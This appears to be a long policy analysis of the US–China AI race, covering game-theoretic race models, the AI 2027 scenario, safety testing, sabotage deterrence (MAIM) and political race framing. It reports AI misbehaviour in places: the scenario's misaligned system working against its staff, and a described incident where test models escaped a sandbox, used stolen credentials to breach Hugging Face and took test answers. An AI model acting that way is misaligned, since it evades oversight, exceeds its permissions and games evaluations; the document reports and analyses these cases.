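In both columns, the race is safest when teams know no one's strength, not even their own. When skill matters a lot, it is also safer for teams to know only their own strength than to know everyone's. A team that can't see its rival's strength takes large risks only if it is weak, and weak teams rarely win. But a strong team that can see a rival close behind will cut corners too. AI companies know part of their rivals' strength, because companies publish test scores for released models but keep their newest systems private.

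Going from two teams to five also raises the chance of disaster, from 35% to 60% when capabilities are public and μ = 2.

### What the model leaves out, and what later models add

The race has a single round, in which precautions always slow a team down and the team with the higher score always wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The teams can't negotiate, and they get no warning from small accidents. In practice, some safety work also improves the product, since businesses pay for models that follow instructions, and such work puts a company at little disadvantage in the race.

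Converting a lead in months into Δ requires knowing how long full precautions would take. If they would delay a project by 24 months, a seven-month lead gives a Δ of about 0.29, and with *e* = 0.8 the leader's safety is about 0.36. If they would take six months, the same lead is enough for complete safety. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take for AI more capable than people.

Robert Trager, a political scientist, and several co-authors have relaxed some of these assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, the chance that side *i* beats side *j* is

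σ(*m* × (*kᵢ* − *kⱼ*)),

where *k* is capability minus safety, σ is the same S-shaped function used to score AI models, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 6, a side that is ahead by 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. As *m* grows without limit the better side always wins, and the earlier result, min(1, Δ/*e*), returns. Races are usually safer when *m* is low, because cutting corners is then less likely to bring victory. Luck also changes the advice about secrecy. Unless the race is very decisive, public information is safer than private, since rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less.

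The missile race of the 1950s is an example of the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own missiles as fast as it could. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviets had four. A false belief that a rival is ahead can thus have the same effect as a real lead. Even if they were wrong, headlines like those about Kimi K3 in July 2026 could make American labs less careful.

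Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the loser's project can cause a disaster, which seems more realistic for AI. A Chinese system that escaped control would be dangerous even if an American one were better. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because the other's carelessness may cause a disaster anyway. In the version where neither side knows its capability, with *e* = 0.8, both cut their precautions by 40% if the two projects contribute equally to the danger.

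*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model in which a longer lead can make a race more dangerous, depending on the follower. If the follower is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, it holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, so a clear lead is safer. But if it is very hostile and fairly capable, it gambles on the technology while it is behind, and the shared risk falls once it draws level. China is certainly capable, so if its leaders came to see an American victory as nearly as bad as a catastrophe, lengthening the US lead could make them more reckless. In the same model, making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because the rivals then use more dangerous versions of it.

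In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the follower gives up the dangerous technology. When the prize for being first is large, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large.

All these models assume that players calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had 338 people play a simple race in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but added to their own risk of a setback. People didn't play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

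Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the previous round. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds were about 80% higher. People who were behind also took more risks, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the players were members of the public playing for small sums, not heads of AI labs. Still, the findings fit the idea that racers respond more to each other than to the size of the danger.

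### *AI 2027*

The best-known story about such a race is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), a detailed scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. China steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027, and by the autumn DeepCent is about two months behind. By then OpenBrain's newest system does most of the company's research, and the staff find signs that it is misaligned and working against them. The story has two endings, one in which a committee of executives and officials chooses to carry on with quick fixes, and one in which it chooses to restrict the system and build one they understand better.

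If the committee carries on, the system designs a successor to serve the system's own aims, and AI kills everyone in 2030. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and takes over other American companies' computing power to protect its lead. OpenBrain ends up with AI that obeys it, but a very small group of people then holds most of the power.

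The lead is the same size in both endings when the committee votes, so the outcome depends on whether the leader uses it for safety. The happier ending also requires luck, because the warning signs have to appear in time and the researchers have to fix the problem within months. If real alignment took years, a committee with a two-month lead could vote to slow down and still fail.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have changed their dates several times. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, by January 2026 they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved their dates earlier, with Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" going from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading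 company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group thinks it was roughly right to predict that China would lag by about six months, but it also expected Beijing to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hasn't happened. It now doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI are as secure as it had imagined OpenBrain would be by this point. This matters because a company can't use a lead to work on safety if a rival steals its best model.

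Their advice has also become more ambitious. Their July 2026 follow-up recommends that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that the final stretch of development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year (Axios' *First look* (2026)). No plausible American lead is that long, so the plan depends on an agreement.

### Safety practice in both countries

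Chinese labs publish little about safety. By one count, only three of 13 leading labs had released any safety evaluations of their models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that when testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

These figures show that the safeguards are weak, but not that racing made them weak. They could also be weak because Chinese labs have less money and computing power to spare for testing, and because their government has mostly used "safety" to mean political control. R1-0528 is also an old model by now, and resisting misuse is different from staying under its developer's control. A better score would also give less assurance for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

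The United States offers more direct evidence that a close rival changes behaviour. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days with new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Automated tests, which are faster than the methods used in 2023, might explain part of the difference, but people involved also said testing had become less thorough.

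Most accounts of the report name American rivals. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* mentions Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) adds competition from open-weight models like DeepSeek's, but it is a brief second-hand article. There is therefore a fairly good case that domestic competition has shortened American testing, but only a weak one that Chinese competition has.

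A small extension of the Armstrong model gives each follower its own level of enmity, *e*. As before, full precautions are assumed to take 24 months. Suppose an American rival is one month behind and minds losing only moderately (*e* = 0.2), while a Chinese rival is seven months behind and minds much more (*e* = 0.8). The American rival starts to gamble if the leader's safety goes above 0.21, and the Chinese rival does so above 0.36. To keep both from gambling, the leader has to stay below 0.21, and doubling its lead over China would not raise that limit.

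If the American companies agreed on a common standard of caution, the leader could raise its caution to 0.36, and a longer lead over China would help only then. These numbers are guesses, and if *e* were 0.1 for the American rival, China would limit the leader's caution more than that rival would. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been so close in 2026 that their rivalry probably limits their caution more than China does.

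Governments, as well as competition, influence release dates. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that in the summer of 2026 the US government made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. A government can evidently slow the leading companies during a race, although Nolan describes the process as having few rules and little transparency.

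### Losing control, and why nobody slows down alone

That summer OpenAI also disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and onto the internet. The models used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and got the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests. The failure is a small example of what people mean by losing control of AI, though no one has shown that competition caused it.

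*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race makes larger failures more likely because it leaves less time to work on alignment and draws money and people away from safety research. A race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on the research both need. In a bad enough race, officials might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

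Some people inside the labs already think the risk is high. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a large step towards human-level AI.

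Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which collected these remarks, also quotes a sceptic, the New York legislator Alex Bores. He said that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI did pause part of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, so a company in a close race can stop for a while, but it is much less certain that it would stop for long enough to fix a serious problem.

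The usual explanation for why labs keep racing is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this description. It argues that racing adds so much risk, and makes the opponent so much more likely to race, that it isn't in a country's own interest.

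In the Armstrong model, the case for racing depends on how bad a rival's victory would be as well as on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose two equal sides can race, with an even chance of winning, or one can drop out and let the other proceed with complete safety. If *e*, which measures how bad a rival's victory would be, is 0.8, dropping out is worth 0.2, and racing is worth more than that unless the chance of disaster is above two-thirds. If *e* is 0.4, dropping out becomes the better choice once the chance of disaster passes 25%. The choice also depends on whether the rival would really slow down once it was alone, and neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to believe the other would.

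Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on what a race costs. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger at each moment is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × exp(−*S*),

where *h* is the danger of having systems this capable at all, *k* is the added danger of each step forward, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. With ordinary safety research, a year's extra knowledge cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

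In one illustrative model, three racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule slowed them all to the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements taken from the AI Futures Project, so the result is not a forecast. It also depends on safety knowledge growing steadily over time. If researchers could learn little about controlling a more capable system until they had built it, slowing down would help much less.

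Gan finds that the contest for commercial leadership accounts for most of the added danger when the racing risk is 75%, and a little under half when it is 25%. The rest comes from each lab bearing only part of the risk it creates. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down less than it does. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so they would have no reason to race. China's open-weight releases don't go that far, because they come after a delay and much of the research behind them stays private.

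In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading American labs, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Two months later, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

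The accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before, because each lab still gains as much from moving first. In the same model, making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the assumed level, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. No Chinese company has signed the accord, so an American lab that wanted to slow down would still have to consider what Moonshot or DeepSeek might do with the extra time.

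## How a large lead could provoke a conflict

A longer lead over China might relieve some of the pressure on American labs to cut corners, but it could also give China a reason to attack them. A state that expects a rival to become permanently stronger may fight while it still has a chance, which political scientists call a preventive attack. Japan went to war with a much stronger United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected their position to keep getting worse.

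Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, considers this the path to war most relevant to an AI race. His essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and individual researchers. An attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins. A country that was ahead might also attack to stop its rivals catching up.

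### When an attack would look worthwhile

The follower's motive to act preventively depends on three premises. The leader must be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals. The follower must see this coming in time, and sabotage or force must be able to stop it.

The first premise usually depends on recursive self-improvement, which might let the first country to achieve it turn a lead of months into one of years. That country might then develop superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, and use it to design weapons that nobody else could match.

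A rough formula shows how the premises fit together. Suppose the follower thinks the leader has a probability *d* of gaining a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, and that an attack has a probability *q* of preventing it. If subordination would cost the follower *L*, and attacking would cost it *C* (including any retaliation), an attack looks worthwhile when

*d* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Let *L* be 100. If a missile strike has an even chance of working and would bring the attacker a loss of 40, it makes sense only if *d* is above 0.8. A covert cyberattack that would bring a loss of 2 makes sense once *d* passes 0.2, even if it has only a 10% chance of working. A growing lead should therefore provoke sabotage well before open war, although sabotage can start a war if the victim retaliates.

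Mueller describes three ways to prevent such attacks, and each changes one term in the formula. Protecting data centres lowers *q*, threatening retaliation raises *C*, and reassuring the rival about life under American leadership lowers *L*.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on a similar argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its place as a great power, or the Communist Party its hold on the country, if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that China acts and the United States backs down. The same guesses imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States carries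 on anyway, which is the outcome most likely to lead to a major war.

### How it looks from Beijing

Many people in China already see American policy as containment. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Wang Jisi, an international relations scholar at Peking University, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2021 that Chinese leaders have long seen American interference in their political system as a leading threat to national security. People who think this way will see chip controls as part of a plan to hold China down, whatever reasons Washington gives.

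American writing about AI can add to the suspicion. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) cites Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" for a permanent version of the dominance the United States and its allies enjoyed after the Soviet collapse. The Chinese Communist Party associates 1991 with its Soviet counterpart's loss of power.

Chinese leaders can resent containment without expecting imminent defeat, though. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official Chinese thinking find no expectation of a sudden, decisive disadvantage. Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence.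 Chinese leaders may therefore think *L* is very large but *d* is still small, in which case they have little reason to attack yet.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that the United States and China would each sabotage the other's bid for dominance before it succeeded, and that because both know this, neither should try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

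Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. A state that detected one in a rival country would start by covertly interfering with training runs. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks and eventually to strikes on data centres or power plants. To make this escalation less dangerous, they want governments to tell each other what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities, and develop ways to inspect each other's projects.

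The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. But under MAIM, states threaten to attack first rather than to retaliate. Mazarr thinks this is the opposite of what kept the peace during the Cold War, when neither side could gain from a first strike.

Critics also say that MAIM lacks a clear red line, an act that would reliably trigger a response. This is the plan's main flaw according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute whose co-founder has called for an international halt to frontier AI development. AI is taking over research gradually, so a lab could hand over a little more of the work at a time without ever taking a step that seemed to justify an attack. Once AI did all of it, a rival might have too little time to respond. Inspections would help, but MAIM expects states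 to obtain them by threatening sabotage. MIRI points out that states can hardly threaten to punish violations they can't detect without inspections.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. They also point out that most forecasts expect recursive AI self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. The comparison with the grid is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a lab can move from mostly to fully automated research in private.

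Poor visibility into a rival's AI progress can also make states attack too early. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that a spy agency can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. An agency could also wrongly conclude that a stockpile of chips is for building superintelligence when it is for an ordinary cloud service. If each side fears that such a mistake will lead the other to attack, each has a reason to attack first.

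Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since intelligence agencies will spy on rival labs whatever doctrine their governments adopt. But under a doctrine of sabotage, both sides are also meant to prepare attacks in advance, and neither can be sure that the other is preparing only to deter.

It's also unclear whether sabotage would work. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. A lab can also restart a sabotaged training run from an earlier copy of the model. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects,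 which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are much more fragile than this, because they depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily. For now they are probably right about the few sites that train the best models. But once those models exist, an attacker would have to destroy or disable many more sites to stop people running them.

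*Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that people who want MAIM to work should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity at AI labs. But weak security would let China steal the models, and the United States might lose the lead it was trying to protect. A rival that sees the labs improving their defences may also decide to attack before they finish.

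### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

China has nuclear weapons, so a decisive advantage over it would require neutralising them. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, doubt that even radically advanced AI could do so, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks and would be hard to disrupt with cyberattacks or AI-directed strikes. They also think that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. A lasting victory would therefore require using a temporary lead to conquer China or permanently disable it. Even if neither country could gain a decisive advantage, one might seem close to a superweapon, and its rival might then think that striking first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, offered better odds than waiting.

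James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that to escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon its rival could fire back or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at almost the same moment. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it. The defender could add decoys, move submarines into inland lakes or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country.

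A simple calculation supports Fearon's argument. If a country has 600 warheads, roughly China's estimated stockpile in 2025, and a first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one, six survive on average. If the chances are independent, the probability that none survives is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Even with a missile defence that stops nine in ten of the survivors, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. Real warheads share submarines and launchers, so the exact odds would differ, but a president would need extraordinary confidence in untested systems to order the strike.

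Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then build enough sensors, missiles and interceptors to make a disarming strike realistic, while a country with weaker AI struggled to keep up. On this argument, cheap production on a vast scale would be enough, without a miraculous invention. But the build-up would take time and be hard to hide, and decoys would get cheaper too, so the leader would need an advantage large and lasting enough to build its new forces before the follower could respond.

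*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that a state worried that AI could disarm it might give more people the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or install a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. Either would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, even if AI never became able to disarm anyone.

A nuclear deterrent also protects only what its owner would plausibly risk a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib think that a country with much better AI could win more conventional wars elsewhere without invading its rival. Chinese leaders could therefore be confident that nobody would invade the mainland and still fear losing a war over Taiwan, which matters to them far more than most foreign conflicts matter to US leaders.

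### Whether a large lead would deter

Supporters of a long lead expect it to make China more cautious or, as Anthropic hopes, more cooperative. In the formula, a stronger United States could raise *C* by threatening worse retaliation and lower *q* by defending its data centres better. But the lead also raises *d*, and the two camps disagree about which effect is larger.

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do. A faster and more transparent race could therefore be safer. That would require the leader to show its rival what it has, which is hard to do while protecting its models from theft.

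The early Cold War partly supports the idea that strength deters. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union did not attack it. But the American monopoly did not stop Moscow from blockading West Berlin in 1948 or building its own bomb. The comparison with China is also imperfect, because the Soviets had no good way to hit American bomb factories, whereas China has missiles and hackers that could reach American data centres.

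The record of strikes on nuclear programmes also suggests that deterrence would hold, at least against open attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but both countries were weaker and had no nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration considered a strike on China's nuclear programme and held back, even though China had no bomb yet. A Chinese strike on American data centres would be much riskier than any of these, because the United States is stronger and has a large nuclear arsenal.

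China may also have a better option than attacking. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, copy the technology and try to use it more effectively. Sabotage would then damage the research that Chinese spies hoped to steal. But American measures against distillation and chip imports, which lengthen the lead, also make this peaceful way of catching up less promising.

Chinese behaviour could show whether a growing US lead provokes China or deters it. If the lead provokes China, its hackers would probably turn from stealing models to damaging training runs and power supplies, and its officials would probably begin to describe American superintelligence as a threat to the regime's survival. If the lead deters China, Beijing would probably put less pressure on Taiwan and become more willing to accept inspections. Some signs would fit either view, such as China's nuclear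 expansion, which began before the current AI race, and Xi's calls for cooperation on AI safety. In April 2025 MIRI asked why nobody seemed to be sabotaging rival AI projects yet. One possible explanation is that the American lead has never been large enough to test either view.

### Why the size of the lead matters

Carelessness is a greater danger when rivals are nearly level, but the trailing country's motive for preventive action probably grows as the leader pulls away. Delaney argues that China is unlikely to fear being overpowered if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. If China can expect to match today's American models within a year, it gains little by risking a war to stop them. A Chinese government that was two years behind, short of chips and watching AI take over American research might not expect to catch up.

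The danger need not keep rising. If the United States could protect its AI projects from any attack, *q* would fall to almost zero, and China would have little reason to strike. But the United States would first have to go through a period when its lead was alarming and its data centres were still vulnerable. The danger also depends on what Chinese leaders believe, as well as on the measured gap. If they became convinced that recursive self-improvement was about to begin in California, a six-month lead could frighten them as much as a two-year lead.

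*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare for such a period instead of trying to win the race outright, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would add formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. Neither government could fully trust such a promise, but each would gain less by breaking it if the other's data centres were dispersed and well defended.

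## How talk of a race changes policy

Chinese leaders judge American intentions partly by what American politicians and executives say, and many of them say the two countries are in a race. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest with a finish line that one country will win. Critics say that this framing describes the rivalry wrongly, that it changes what governments do (mostly by helping companies avoid regulation), and that it makes the rivalry worse by pushing China to behave as Americans fear. They often run these claims together, but each needs its own evidence, because race framing could be accurate and still provoke Beijing, or be wrong and have no effect on policy.

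### From Facebook to DeepSeek

Mollenkamp reports in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* that Senator Ted Cruz warned about losing AI leadership to China and Russia as early as 2016. The fear spread in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The most detailed history of what followed is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper its author co-wrote with other critics of the race framing.

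In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of users. Senators were asking whether to regulate companies like his, and Zuckerberg said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Congress passed no general privacy law in the years that followed, but his warning may have made no difference, because Congress had already failed to pass one long before anyone worried about Chinese AI.

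Other companies picked up the argument. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology firms, describes how industry used it against antitrust and data-privacy rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses first linked lightly regulated AI to American values, and that several senators then took up the theme. That is consistent with companies having taught politicians to talk this way, although Cruz evidently did so without being taught.

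DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's AI order, which had required developers to report basic safety information. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke it. R1 gave Trump's officials a new reason for the decision but can't have caused it, since Trump had promised it during his campaign. Within days Trump also told federal agencies to change any policy that might hold AI back. Democrats were alarmed too. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said people were calling R1 the "Sputnik moment" for AI, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

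### The Action Plan and the fight over state laws

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It proposes to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage state AI laws and have the government buy more AI, especially for the military. Companies had asked for much of this in the same terms. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times, Transformer found, and used the rivalry to argue for faster building, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Google's submission described a global competition whose outcome "policy decisions will determine".

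Federal agencies could carry out many of these measures on their own, but only Congress could block state laws outright. A draft of that summer's budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The leader of a technology trade group called this moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements urged Americans not to let China get the upper hand, according to Arbel and Tokson. Three weeks before the Action Plan appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

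Republican leaders tried again later that year and failed. In December, Trump instead signed an executive order telling Sacks and another adviser to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress (Toscano and Stone 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*).

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The moratorium is a counterexample, because some conservatives who wanted to beat China opposed it. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* explains why. It argues that light oversight won't make China win, but that the United States could lose if people don't trust American AI enough to use it. It concludes that Congress should pass federal standards before it overrides the states.

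### A cancelled signing and Kimi K3

The clearest case of the race framing changing a policy came in May 2026. Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary programme in which the government would test powerful new models 90 days before their release. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Two weeks later he signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30. This account comes from Sheehan (2026), *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. A politician's stated reason isn't always the real one, and companies had their own reasons to prefer a shorter wait, but Trump himself cited the lead over China when he cancelled the signing.

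Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the facts contradict the argument. China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years, and in that time its companies largely caught up. A 2023 regulation made developers register their generative models and test them extensively before release. At first, some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI altogether, but Chinese models then improved rapidly. Sheehan doesn't claim that the rules helped. He thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more, and he notes that China wrote narrow rules that it could revise quickly. The rules may still have slowed China's progress, and it might have caught up sooner without them. But his evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that a month of voluntary testing would lose the United States its lead.

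Kimi K3 gave opponents of regulation another chance to make their case. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced the model, David Sacks wrote that its scores were "concerning" and that America was "tying itself in knots". He was no longer AI czar but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he was objecting to bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue.

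Sacks relied on K3's first place in a ranking of web-page coding, although most careful estimates put it about half a year behind the best American models overall. In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord with no penalties, which was much closer to what he wanted than to what Anthropic had proposed. It's unclear how much K3 influenced the accord, since Sacks had been making the same case for years.

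His argument also has a practical difficulty. American regulators can't stop a Chinese lab from releasing an open-weight model, so American rules would bind only one side. That is a real drawback of regulating alone, but the existence of an untested Chinese model doesn't make an untested American one any safer.

### The same fear, opposite policies

Race framing is hard to dismiss as a lobbying trick because it has served more than deregulation. Fear of Chinese AI also produced the export controls of October 2022, which cost American chipmakers sales. Officials in the Biden administration came to believe that whoever built AGI first might gain lasting dominance, and they tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. The fear also brought the Pentagon more money for AI, and its AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

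In Congress, members of both parties use the race to support policies they already favour. Mollenkamp quotes a Kentucky Republican who wanted more coal power for data centres, and a New York Democrat who accused Trump of giving up America's advantages by selling chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to make certain chips report their location, and the committee's chairman said the bill was about "winning the AI arms race". Even Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

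Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, says in the same article that "the competition itself is real," but that people use the story of a race to justify policies they should have to defend on their merits. Some of those policies are easier to defend than others. Chip controls directly affect how much computing power China has, while waiving environmental reviews for mineral refineries affects it far less directly, if at all.

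Dropping the word "race" wouldn't settle much of the policy debate either. Anthropic's *2028* paper rejects the idea of a finish line and still urges Washington to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Those positions are consistent because a lead can be useful even if it doesn't end the competition. But supporters of this view need to explain what each extra month is worth, and talk of winning or losing lets people skip that question.

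### Who pays for the message

Companies that stand to gain from talk of a race have promoted it for years. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that his company could match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

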